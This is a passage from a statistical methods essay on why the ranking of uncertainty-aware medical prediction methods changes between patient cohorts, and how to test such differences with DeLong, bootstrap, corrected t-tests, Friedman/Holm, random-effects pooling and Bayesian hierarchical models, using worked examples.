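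## Why the best method changes with the cohort

In the Lee cohort, Song and colleagues' Bayesian network has the best AUROC of the three families. In the Franzosa 2019B cohort it has the worst, at 0.838 against 0.938 for the ensemble. These values correspond to 67 and 75 correctly ranked pairs out of 80, where each pair has one patient with each disease, so the cohort probably has eight test patients with one disease and ten with the other. Each patient is then in at least eight pairs, so one patient whom the two methods rank at opposite ends of the list could account for the whole difference. Estimating how many such reversals between cohorts chance alone would produce is a better first step than looking for a cause in the hospital or its patients.

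### How many reversals to expect from chance

Suppose one method's true AUROC is 0.02 higher than another's in every cohort, and the standard error of the paired difference is 0.05. The observed difference then varies roughly normally around 0.02, and the probability that it falls below zero is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.05}\right)=\Phi(-0.4)\approx 0.34,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worse method looks better in about a third of cohorts, or four of twelve, although the cohorts differ only in which patients happened to be in them. Among the twelve differences, the largest would typically be near 0.10 and the smallest near −0.06, which could easily pass for a contrast between two hospitals. The better method would lead in all twelve less than 1% of the time.

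Adding patients reduces reversals slowly. Quadrupling the number of patients per cohort would halve the standard error but still leave reversals in 21% of cohorts. Reducing that to 5% would take about sixteen times the original number of patients. If three methods were equally good, each would come first in about four of the twelve cohorts.

Each cohort may also supply different training patients, which adds a second source of noise. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* by drawing 50 training sets of each size and testing on the same cases every time. The models predicted a number rather than a diagnosis. On simulated data with 50 training cases, Monte Carlo dropout was clearly better than the ensemble on average, but it would come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments.

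*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) uses each paper's published results to estimate the probability that its new method is no better than the one it reportedly beat. It concludes that common sample sizes are often too small to support such claims. False claims were more likely for classification than for segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour), even though the classification studies had larger test sets (a median of 500 images, compared with 62 for segmentation). One likely reason is that segmentation gets a graded score on every image, while a classification is only right or wrong.

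Chance does not always explain why results differ between cohorts. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, tested a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage in 14 cohorts of 60 to 3,552 patients, each time fitting it on the other 13. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, and sampling error explained only about 8% of the variation. But these are scores for one model, and large real differences between cohorts can raise or lower every method's score without changing which method is best.

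### Real causes and the metrics they move

| What differs between cohorts | AUROC | AUPRC and F1 at a fixed cut-off | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | No change | Usually rise with prevalence | Rises if the method was calibrated at another prevalence |
| Spread of patients' risks | Rises as the risks spread out | Usually rise too | No change for a perfectly calibrated method |
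| Number of training patients | Usually rises with more patients | Usually rise | Usually falls with more patients |
| Site and equipment | Usually falls at a new site | Usually fall | Usually rises |
| Random errors in the diagnoses | Moves towards 0.5 | Usually fall | Calibrated methods look over-confident |

**Prevalence.** A method that predicts 0.8 for 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and 0.2 for everyone else, is perfectly calibrated at 50% prevalence. If prevalence is 10% and the same shares of sick and healthy patients get each prediction, its AUROC is still 0.80. But only 31% of the patients given 0.8 are now sick, and only 3% of those given 0.2, so its true ECE rises from 0 to 0.26. F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.44 because precision falls.

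A second method in the same example ranks patients identically but gives them predicted probabilities of 0.31 and 0.03. Its ECE is 0 in the 10% cohort and 0.33 in the 50% cohort, so the best method on ECE changes with the cohort even though both methods' predictions contain the same information. Correcting each method's intercept on separate patients from each cohort removes most of this difference.

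**Case mix.** Prevalence can stay the same while patients' risks move closer together. Imagine a model that knows every patient's true risk, in two cohorts where half the patients have the lower risk and half the higher:

| | Risks of 0.1 and 0.9 | Risks of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| AUPRC (average precision) | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| F1 at 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
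| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| True calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected ECE with 50 patients, two bins | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The second cohort's model is the best possible from the same information, but its AUROC of 0.60 looks poor. Its F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 is lower than the 0.67 from flagging everyone. Its ECE also looks worse, but only because outcomes vary more when risks are near 0.5.

Whether a new cohort mainly changes AUROC or calibration may depend on the direction of causation between the predictors and the outcome. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that in diagnosis, the disease usually causes the measurements. If only the share of sick patients changes, AUROC stays stable and calibration gets worse. In prognosis, patients' characteristics usually cause the later outcome. A perfectly calibrated model then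 stays calibrated if only the mix of characteristics changes, but its AUROC changes.

In 1,170 tests of cardiovascular models on new patients, changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of these tests involved diagnostic models, and there were no usable data on calibration. In practice, diagnostic models also often include causes of disease, such as age. The rule is a useful first guess, but the calibration intercept of the prognostic haemorrhage model in de Winkel and colleagues' study still ranged from −1.40 to 0.75.

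### Telling case mix from a worse model

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a check, the model-based AUROC, which is the AUROC a model would get in a cohort if all its predicted probabilities were correct. It is estimated with the same simulation as the ECE reference value, with AUROC in place of ECE and at least 100 repeats.

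In their simulations, narrowing the case mix lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88 although the model remained correct. The model-based AUROC also fell, to 0.88 or 0.89, so case mix explained the drop. In another simulation, the predicted risks were more spread out, but the model's main predictor had a weaker effect than before. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 while the model-based AUROC rose to 0.96, so the AUROC alone would not have shown that the model no longer fitted its patients.

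They also developed a model for death after brain injury in one trial and tested it in 14 other studies. Its AUROC was 0.68 in one study and 0.69 in another. The model-based values were 0.69 and 0.77, so the model did about as well as the case mix allowed in the first study but worse than that in the second.

The haemorrhage cohorts contain similar contrasts:

| Cohort | Patients in poor condition on arrival | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC | Calibration slope |
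|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHAST | 0% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| ISAT | 4% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| IMASH | 36% | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

IHAST and ISAT had almost no patients in poor condition, so risk varied less among their patients. Risk varied substantially in IMASH, but the model captured almost none of that variation. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the IMASH result to case mix, but by Nieboer and colleagues' definition, the gap between 0.52 and 0.78 suggests that the predictors worked differently there. Differences in recording or coding could also be responsible.

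The check works only with reasonably calibrated probabilities. On the ten patients, the model-based AUROC is about 0.88 for method B, close to the observed 0.875. For method A it is about 0.63, against an observed 0.917, because A's probabilities are too close together. Comparisons of methods should therefore use the same well-calibrated reference model to measure case mix in every cohort. Otherwise each method's over- or under-confidence will look like a property of the patients.

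### Lower scores and a different order

A narrow case mix lowers the ceiling for every method, which by itself gives no reason to prefer a different one. The order changes when the methods have different strengths and the cohorts call on them in different proportions. Suppose method C is very good at recognising severe disease, and method D is better with mild disease. AUROC is an average over sick patients, so each method's result is a weighted average of its AUROCs for the two groups:

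| | Severe cases against healthy patients | Mild cases against healthy patients | Cohort with 80% severe cases | Cohort with 20% severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.95 | 0.65 | **0.89** | 0.71 |
| Method D | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | **0.77** |

Both methods do worse in the milder cohort, but C loses 0.18 and D only 0.06. The average drop of 0.12 reflects the change of cohort, but the best method changes because C loses more than D. If a paper reports only that "performance fell at the second hospital", readers can't tell whether the choice of method should change.

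Some methods may also be more sensitive than others to changes between cohorts. On Fredsgaard and colleagues' 22 molecule datasets, LightGBM ranged from first place to last on the main performance metric. The ensemble of dropout networks won fewer datasets, but it always finished in the top four on the regression datasets. Researchers who care more about avoiding a bad result in the next cohort than about the number of wins would choose the ensemble.

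### Training size

Training set size can explain a difference between cohorts only if the researchers trained separate models for each cohort or left out one cohort at a time. Song and colleagues trained on all eight cohorts together, so they tested the same models on every cohort, though the number of training patients from each hospital still varied.

A Bayesian prior is the clearest example of something that can help in a small cohort and hurt in a larger one. Consider a single weight in a simple model, with a true value of 1, and a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior is too narrow, so it pulls the estimate too far towards zero, but it also steadies it:

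| Training patients | Typical error without the prior | Typical error with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 | **0.90** |
| 500 | **0.45** | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | **0.14** | 0.15 |

The errors are root mean squares, assuming a standard error of 1.41 with 50 patients. At that size, the estimate is so noisy that the prior's pull towards zero reduces the error overall. With 500 patients, the estimate would be more accurate without the prior. By 5,000, the prior has little effect. Tuning the prior width for each training set would reduce the problem.

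In a real neural network, the prior may not help even with 50 training cases. *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) notes that Bayesian networks' predictions and uncertainty estimates often get worse with small or very imbalanced samples. A fixed dropout rate raises the same issue as a fixed prior, and in one of Zhan and colleagues' datasets the ensemble overtook dropout between 100 and 200 training cases.

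### Site and equipment

A new hospital may use a different scanner, store images differently, and have staff who take measurements differently. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports that predictors can also be more strongly correlated in one population than in another, which changes how much each one adds to the prediction and can lower the AUROC.

Wang's breast ultrasound benchmark is a good example of a changed order. It compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, two common designs for image analysis, on the task of telling malignant from benign lesions. With four datasets, there were four tests within a dataset and twelve from one dataset to another. Five random seeds and two kinds of input, whole images and crops around the lesion, brought the total to 320 runs. These are the results for the crops, before temperature scaling:

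| | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within a dataset (95% interval) | **0.859** (0.744–0.973) | 0.808 (0.646–0.970) |
| AUROC on another dataset (95% interval) | 0.735 (0.681–0.790) | **0.805** (0.762–0.848) |
| AUROC on another dataset, without BUS-UCLM | 0.802 | **0.824** |
| ECE within a dataset | **0.135** | 0.230 |
| ECE on another dataset | **0.133** | 0.187 |

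The convolutional network's AUROC fell by 0.124 when it moved to another dataset, while the transformer's barely fell. The convolutional network had the lower ECE in both settings. Someone choosing a model for new hospitals would therefore pick the transformer based on AUROC but the convolutional network based on ECE. An internal test would have favored the convolutional network on both metrics.

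I would not put much weight on the internal half of this reversal, because the intervals are based on four datasets and overlap almost completely. The external half depends heavily on BUS-UCLM, a dataset with only 38 patient identifiers. Without it, the transformer's lead shrinks from 0.070 to 0.022. The transformer also received larger images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network design. With whole images, the two designs scored nearly the same on other datasets, at 0.672 and 0.666.

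*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports results for two variants of the three uncertainty-aware families, none of which Wang tested, on eye photographs of people with diabetes. On photographs from the training source, an ensemble of dropout networks had an AUROC of 0.925, against 0.914 for a single dropout network. On photographs from another country, the values were 0.941 and 0.940. When each method referred its most uncertain half of the cases to an expert, the single network had a slightly higher AUROC on the rest, at 0.874 against 0.868. Both methods had higher AUROCs on the full data from the other country than on the full data from the training source, so a change of site does not always lower the score.

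### When the pipeline changes with the cohort

The way a study prepares its data can reverse the order even if the patients stay the same. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, rebuilt two published systems for detecting heart murmurs in sound recordings, each with its own preparation steps and network. HMS-Net is a convolutional network, and BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a recording in sequence. Both used the same 942 patients and 3,046 recordings, divided into five folds by patient. The researchers added four kinds of artificial noise at several strengths and compared ten dropout passes with an ensemble:

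| Mean ECE | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| HMS-Net | **0.314** | 0.328 |
| BiLSTM | 0.222 | **0.210** |

The differences are small, but the order within each system was the same for every type and strength of noise. All these tests reused the same patients and networks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. HMS-Net originally had no dropout, and Ladislaus and colleagues added a single dropout layer near the end, which may have put dropout at a disadvantage in that system. The ensembles combined networks from four of the five folds. In ordinary cross-validation, four of the five networks are trained on any given patient, so the result also depends on which patients the ensembles were tested on.

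This result shows why a comparison across cohorts needs the same pipeline for every cohort. If one hospital's recordings had gone through HMS-Net and another's through BiLSTM, the reversal would have looked like a difference between hospitals. Because the result comes from a single cohort, it cannot show that the best method differs between cohorts.

The same study shows that noisy equipment can affect one system far more than another. On clean recordings, HMS-Net had a higher weighted accuracy, a score that counts murmurs more heavily, than BiLSTM (0.802 versus 0.746). Under the harshest noise, HMS-Net's plain accuracy fell to 0.23, while BiLSTM's never fell below about 0.68. This may be partly because the preparation steps made the noise effectively stronger for HMS-Net and weaker for BiLSTM.

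### Label quality

Every metric treats the recorded diagnosis as the truth. If a share $\alpha$ of the patients recorded as sick are healthy, a share $\beta$ of those recorded as healthy are sick, and these errors have nothing to do with the patients' data, the AUROC that a researcher can expect to observe is

$$0.5+(1-\alpha-\beta)(\text{AUROC}-0.5).$$

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82, and one of 0.85 becomes 0.78. The methods stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, so chance reverses the order more often. At 50% prevalence, patients with a correctly predicted risk of 0.90 would appear to have a disease rate of 0.82, so a perfectly calibrated method would look over-confident.

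Labelling errors that depend on the patients' data can change how the methods rank. If one hospital records a diagnosis whenever a scan looks suspicious and another waits for a biopsy, a method that predicts the diagnosis from how suspicious the scan looks will score better at the first hospital.

Doctors also disagree about difficult cases, and a majority vote hides this. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, kept the disagreement by using "soft" metrics. If two of three doctors see a disease, the image counts as two thirds sick and one third healthy. With $y_i$ as the share of doctors who call patient $i$ sick, and patients sorted from the highest prediction down, the soft AUROC is

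$$\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}(1-y_i)\,y_j}{\sum_i y_i\;\sum_i(1-y_i)}.$$

When the doctors are unanimous, this is the ordinary AUROC. On the ten patients, A leads B by 0.042 because it ranks patient 4 above patient 7. If only two of three doctors had called patient 4 sick, and one of three had called patient 7 sick, the lead would fall to 0.014. Ranking a doubtful pair correctly adds less to a soft metric, so a model whose lead comes from such pairs can lose it.

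Lionetti and colleagues tested four standard image networks with a logistic regression on top. In detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each read by three experts, EfficientNet-b0 had the best AUROC but fell to third on soft AUROC, behind VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The table compares the first two:

| | AUROC | Soft AUROC | AUPRC | Soft AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | **0.958** | 0.903 | 0.216 | 0.191 |
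| VGG-16 | 0.928 | **0.924** | **0.232** | **0.224** |

Across 13 reported image-reading tasks, the top-ranked model changed in four when soft AUROC replaced AUROC. Some of these changes reflect tiny differences in score. Among ten competition entries for detecting an enlarged heart, the entry with the best AUROC dropped to sixth on soft AUROC, but it scored only 0.004 below the new leader.

The researchers also redrew the doctors' opinions at random 1,000 times. The soft version gave significantly more stable rankings in eight of nine tasks for AUPRC and three of nine for AUROC. This test accounts for uncertainty in the doctors' opinions but not for uncertainty about which patients were in the test set, which is often the larger problem in a small cohort. Soft metrics are worth reporting if the doctors' separate opinions are available, particularly if doctors disagree much more in one cohort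 than in another.

### Describing each cohort before comparing methods

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, which explains a reporting guideline, notes that a model's performance can vary with prevalence, study design and eligibility criteria. Researchers should record these and the other likely causes of a reversal in the methods' ranking before seeing any scores, because afterwards they can explain almost any reversal by pointing to some difference between two hospitals.

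1. **Count the patients.** Give the number of sick and healthy patients in the training and test sets, and the number of records per patient.
2. **Describe the recruitment.** State the type of clinic, the dates, who was eligible, and whether sick and healthy patients came from the same source. Give the share of mild and severe cases.
3. **List the equipment and preparation steps.** Include the scanner or test kit, the software, the missing values and any step that differs between cohorts.
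4. **Explain the diagnoses.** State who made them, by what standard and how often the readers disagreed.
5. **Measure the spread of risk.** Apply one calibrated reference model, such as a logistic regression on a few shared predictors, to every cohort. Report the standard deviation of its logits and its model-based AUROC. In Nieboer and colleagues' simulation of a narrower case mix, the standard deviation was 25% lower than in the development data.
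6. **Test how different the cohorts are.** De Winkel and colleagues used a "membership model", which predicts from a patient's characteristics and outcome which cohort the patient came from. The higher its AUROC, the more the cohorts differ. In small cohorts the model needs cross-validation, or overfitting will make any two cohorts look different.
7. **Write down the expected changes.** For each pair of cohorts, state which metrics should move for every method and whether there is a reason for the order to change.

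If two cohorts differ only in prevalence, AUPRC should change and AUROC should not. If the methods' ranking by AUROC reverses, that is a reason to check the paired standard error first, then the scanners and diagnoses. If one cohort has mostly severe cases, the researcher can compute AUROC separately for mild and severe cases, each against the same healthy patients, and see whether the ranking still changes within each group. With eight sick patients in a cohort, these groups will usually be too small to show whether it does.

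## Testing whether one method is better

Only 13% of 126 image classification papers from a large medical imaging conference in 2023 backed their claims with a significance test, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*. The top method's median lead in accuracy was 0.01. In 86% of the papers, the probability that the top method was no better than the runner-up was above 5%, and in 58% it was above 30%.

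Leads this small can easily arise by chance. Suppose that one of two methods is right and the other wrong on 15% of the images. With 500 test images, the median in these papers, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly √(0.15/500) = 0.017, which is larger than the typical lead. With 4,000 images, it is 0.006. The paper's simulations also suggest that test sets need to be at least eight times the median size. Its percentages are estimates because the researchers didn't have the raw predictions and had to infer from other data how often two methods are right on the same images.

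### Two methods on the same patients

Because methods tested on the same patients tend to struggle with the same ones, the standard error of the difference depends on the correlation $r$ between their scores:

$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

In a cohort with 15 sick and 45 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.074. If two methods had unrelated errors, their AUROCs would have to differ by 0.21 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The required difference falls to 0.11 if the errors have a correlation of 0.7, and to 0.065 if the correlation is 0.9.

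DeLong's test estimates this standard error for AUROC directly from the patients' scores. For each sick patient, the researcher calculates the share of healthy patients ranked below them by each method and subtracts one share from the other. For each healthy patient, the calculation uses the share of sick patients ranked above them. If $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the variances of these differences among the sick and the healthy patients, then

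$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{v_1}{n_1}+\frac{v_0}{n_0}}.$$

On the ten patients, methods A and B differ only in the order of patients 4 and 7. Patient 4 ranks above 4 of the 6 healthy patients under A and 3 of 6 under B, a difference of 1/6. Patient 7 ranks below all four sick patients under A and three of them under B, a difference of 1/4. All the other differences are zero. A's lead in AUROC is 0.042, with a standard error of 0.059, which gives p = 0.48. The normal approximation behind this p-value is unreliable with only four sick patients, but a change in the order of one pair would be weak evidence under any test.

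The paired bootstrap works for other metrics too:

1. Draw a new sample of patients with replacement, keeping the numbers of sick and healthy patients the same.
2. Compute the metric for both methods on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Comparing two methods on the same resamples preserves the benefit of pairing. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had several voice recordings per person, and they drew 2,000 resamples of people rather than individual recordings.

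With ten patients, we can work out the bootstrap result exactly. The difference in AUROC is positive in the 45% of resamples that contain both patient 4 and patient 7, and zero in the rest. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.25, but this doesn't rule out that B ranks patients better, because resampling can only repeat disagreements already in the data, and here there is just one. Bootstrap intervals can mislead in the same way whenever a few patients account for the whole difference.

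A paired t-test over patients works for the Brier score in a cohort of reasonable size, because each patient has their own difference in squared error between the two methods. On the ten patients, B's Brier score is lower by 0.051, with a standard error of 0.052. When F1 is bootstrapped, each method should keep its cut-off in every resample. The bootstrap is unreliable for ECE in small cohorts, so testing the Brier score or log loss is safer.

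All these tests treat the trained networks as fixed. Eve and colleagues distinguish comparing finished predictors from comparing learning algorithms, whose results also vary with the training data and the random seed. A hospital choosing between two finished products needs only the first kind of comparison. But a significant DeLong test between one ensemble and one dropout network does not show that ensembles generally outperform dropout.

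### The t-test on cross-validation folds

Comparing learning algorithms takes several training runs, which cross-validation provides. But the differences between two methods across folds are not independent, as an ordinary paired t-test assumes they are. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their patients, and each repeat uses all the same patients again.

The usual remedy is a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, explain in a tutorial on comparing classifiers. With $J$ fold differences that have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$,

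$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J}+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

The ordinary test leaves out the second term under the root. Suppose the mean difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, and both stay the same as the researcher repeats five-fold cross-validation:

| Repeats | Fold differences | Ordinary t | Ordinary p | Corrected t | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
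| 1 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.83 | 0.007 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 500 | 8.94 | below 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

With the ordinary test, running more repeats can make a small difference significant without recruiting new patients. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) explains why the corrected test prevents this. More repeats shrink only the first term. More folds shrink the second term but make each fold's score noisier, and the two effects roughly cancel. Only recruiting more people helps, and the corrected t grows with the square root of their number.

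The correction can change a study's conclusion. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) includes an example with 50 per-fold differences, where the ordinary test gives t = 4.42 (p = 0.000055) and the corrected test gives t = 1.73 (p = 0.091).

The corrected test is still approximate. Benavoli and colleagues note that nobody can estimate the correlation between folds from the fold results, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of the data in the test fold. In Eve and colleagues' experiments, extra splits reduced the noise in a method's score by more than this rule implies. The corrected test is therefore probably too cautious in many cases, but this is a much smaller problem than the ordinary test's overconfidence.

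### Twelve cohorts

Suppose a researcher compares a deep ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout in twelve independent cohorts, and the paired difference in AUROC has a standard error of 0.05 in each. From lowest to highest, the ensemble's leads are

−0.07, −0.04, −0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12.

The simplest analysis is the sign test, which only counts wins. If the methods were equally good, each would win a cohort with probability one half, as in a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of at least the observed number of wins:

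| Wins out of 12 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided p | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |

The ensemble's nine wins are not enough, since p falls below 0.05 only at ten. A widely used table in Demšar (2006), *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, also gives ten wins for twelve datasets. The table is labelled "two-tailed", but its 5% values match a one-sided test, which matters for other numbers of cohorts. For eight cohorts it lists seven wins, but the two-sided p-value for seven is 0.07, so a method would have to win all eight in a study like Song and colleagues', which has eight cohorts.

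Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. The researcher ranks the twelve differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the cohorts where the ensemble did worse. These ranks are 1, 4 and 7, which sum to 12 and give p = 0.034. On the same data, the Wilcoxon result is significant at the 0.05 level but the sign test result is not, so the researcher has to choose between the tests before seeing the results.

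Some papers count only the cohorts in which the difference was significant by itself. Here that would leave three wins and no losses, with p = 0.25. Demšar argues that if one method beat another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, this way of counting would discard overwhelming evidence.

Both tests assume that results from different cohorts are independent. Song and colleagues trained each method once on all eight of their cohorts together, so one lucky training run could have improved a method's results on all of them. Leaving out one cohort at a time also creates some dependence, because the training sets overlap.

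Beyond a simple count of wins, a researcher might want to know any of three things about the cohorts, and each has its own tool:

| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| Does one method rank higher consistently? | Friedman test, then Holm-adjusted pairs |
| How large is the difference on average, and how much does it vary? | Random-effects pooling with a prediction interval |
| How likely is it that one method is better in the next cohort? | Bayesian hierarchical model |

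### Consistent ranks

The Friedman test compares three or more methods at once. Add a Bayesian network to the twelve cohorts, and suppose it beats the ensemble in one cohort and dropout in four. Ranking the methods from 1 (best) to 3 in each cohort gives average ranks of 1.33 for the ensemble, 2.08 for dropout and 2.58 for the Bayesian network. If all $k$ methods were equally good, every average rank $R_j$ over $N$ cohorts would be near 2. The test statistic measures how far they are from that:

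$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

Here the Friedman statistic equals 9.5, for a p-value of about 0.009, so the three methods probably do not all perform equally well. To find which ones differ, the researcher divides each difference in average rank by its standard error, $\sqrt{k(k+1)/(6N)}=0.41$, converts the results to p-values, and applies Holm's procedure. This compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

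| Pair | Difference in average rank | p | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble and Bayesian network | 1.25 | 0.002 | 0.017 | Significant |
| Ensemble and dropout | 0.75 | 0.066 | 0.025 | Not significant |
| Dropout and Bayesian network | 0.50 | 0.22 | – | Not tested |

Using ranks limits the effect of an extreme result in one cohort and puts different metrics on the same scale. But it also gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.12, and a cohort of 17 patients the same weight as one of 400. The result of comparing two methods also depends on which other methods are in the study. For example, removing the Bayesian network would change the p-value for the ensemble against dropout from 0.066 to 0.083.

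Fredsgaard and colleagues used this approach in their November 2026 study of drug-like molecules, which is chemistry rather than patient data. Each of the 22 datasets contributed only one rank per method, although that rank rested on 250 scores. The Brier score applied to just the 13 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. The table shows five of the eleven methods, with Holm-adjusted p-values for the comparison with the leader, the ensemble of dropout networks:

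| Method | Average rank, main metric | Adjusted p | Average rank, Brier score | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 2.73 | – | 3.54 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 4.20 | 1.00 | 4.54 | 1.00 |
| LightGBM | 6.36 | 0.0097 | 4.23 | 1.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.91 | below 0.0001 | 7.69 | 0.069 |
| Plain network | 8.70 | below 0.0001 | 8.38 | 0.010 |

LightGBM ranked first on the most datasets by both measures, but its results were uneven, so its average rank on the main metric was significantly worse than the leader's. The study found no significant difference between LightGBM and the leader on the Brier score.

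Adjusting for 55 pairwise comparisons substantially reduces the power to detect differences. On the Brier score, single-network dropout was more than four ranks behind the leader. The p-value for that gap would be about 0.001 if it were the only comparison, but it is 0.069 after adjustment. With only 13 datasets, even large gaps in rank can fail to reach statistical significance.

Fredsgaard and colleagues also checked how often the same method would have come first in a smaller study. With one test fold and one random seed, the top method was the same as in the full study 20.4% of the time on the Brier score and 37.2% of the time on the main metric. Many published comparisons are about this small, and the typical clinical one averages over fewer datasets.

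### Average size of the difference

Averaging differences across unrelated datasets is questionable, because a difference of 0.02 may be trivial on one task and impressive on another. Demšar makes an exception for related problems, such as databases on the same disease from different institutions. A comparison across patient cohorts usually fits that description.

Random-effects pooling treats the observed difference in cohort $i$ as the sum of three parts:

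$$d_i=\mu+u_i+e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the average true difference over all cohorts of this kind, $u_i$ is the real deviation of cohort $i$ from that average, and $e_i$ is sampling error. The standard deviation of $u_i$, written $\tau$, describes how much the true difference varies between cohorts.

In the twelve cohorts, the average lead is 0.045 and the variance of the leads is 0.0037. Sampling error accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of that, which leaves 0.0012 for $\tau^2$, so $\tau$ is about 0.035. When the standard errors differ between cohorts, software weights each cohort by $1/(SE_i^2+\tau^2)$, which gives larger cohorts more weight.

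The standard error of the average is √(0.0037/12) = 0.018. With a t-distribution on 11 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from 0.006 to 0.084, and p is 0.026. The ensemble is better on average. A hospital that was not in the study needs the prediction interval, which also includes the variation between cohorts:

$$\hat\mu\ \pm\ t\,\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+SE_{\hat\mu}^2}=0.045\ \pm\ 2.2\times0.039.$$

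The interval for the true difference at a thirteenth hospital runs from −0.04 to 0.13, so dropout could be better there even though the average over hospitals clearly favours the ensemble. A paper that reports only the interval for the average understates the risk that the ensemble will do worse at a new hospital.

Twelve cohorts are too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely. If the true difference were the same in every cohort, sampling error alone would produce at least this much spread about 13% of the time, so $\tau$ could be zero, but it could also be considerably larger than 0.035. Differences in AUPRC and F1 also depend on prevalence, so pooling them makes most sense after recomputing both metrics at a shared reference prevalence.

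### Probability of superiority

A p-value of 0.034 means that if the methods were equal, a result at least this extreme would have a 3.4% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the ensemble has a 96.6% chance of being better. Benavoli and colleagues think the p-value is the wrong quantity, since two different methods are almost never exactly equal, and want researchers to replace significance tests with Bayesian models.

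Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, proposed a model for this purpose. It resembles random-effects pooling, but it uses every fold result, allows for the correlation between folds, and assumes the true differences follow a Student distribution, so one unusual dataset has less influence. It produces a posterior distribution, the range of plausible values after seeing the data, from which the researcher can read probabilities directly.

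For the twelve cohorts, the t-distributions behind the two intervals above approximate such a model fairly well. The probability that the ensemble is better on average is about 99%, and the probability that it is truly better in the next cohort is about 86%. The two are easy to confuse, but only the second is much use to a new hospital.

Benavoli and colleagues also define a range of differences too small to matter, for instance one percentage point of accuracy. If two methods count as practically equal when their AUROCs differ by no more than 0.01, there is about an 81% chance that the ensemble is better in the next cohort, a 9% chance that dropout is better, and a 10% chance that the two are practically equal.

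The model also moves each cohort's estimate towards the average, because part of any extreme result is probably luck. Each estimate keeps about a third of its distance from the average, since $\tau^2/(\tau^2+SE^2)$ = 0.0012/0.0037. The cohort with a difference of −0.07 moves to about +0.01, and the one with 0.12 moves to 0.07. After this adjustment, the ensemble is ahead in all twelve cohorts, so the three in which dropout appeared to win provide little reason to choose it there.

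The model's weak point is its prior, the assumptions made before seeing the data. The tutorial applied Corani and colleagues' model to 54 datasets, enough to limit the prior's influence. With twelve cohorts, and even more so with five, the result can depend noticeably on the prior for the spread between cohorts. Researchers who use such a model should repeat the analysis with a second, clearly different prior.

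Zhan and colleagues used another hierarchical model to study how rankings change with the amount of training data. They compared six methods on five regression datasets, four of them real, with 50 redrawn training sets at each size from 30 to 500 cases. If $y_{m,i}$ is the score of method $m$ on draw $i$, the model is

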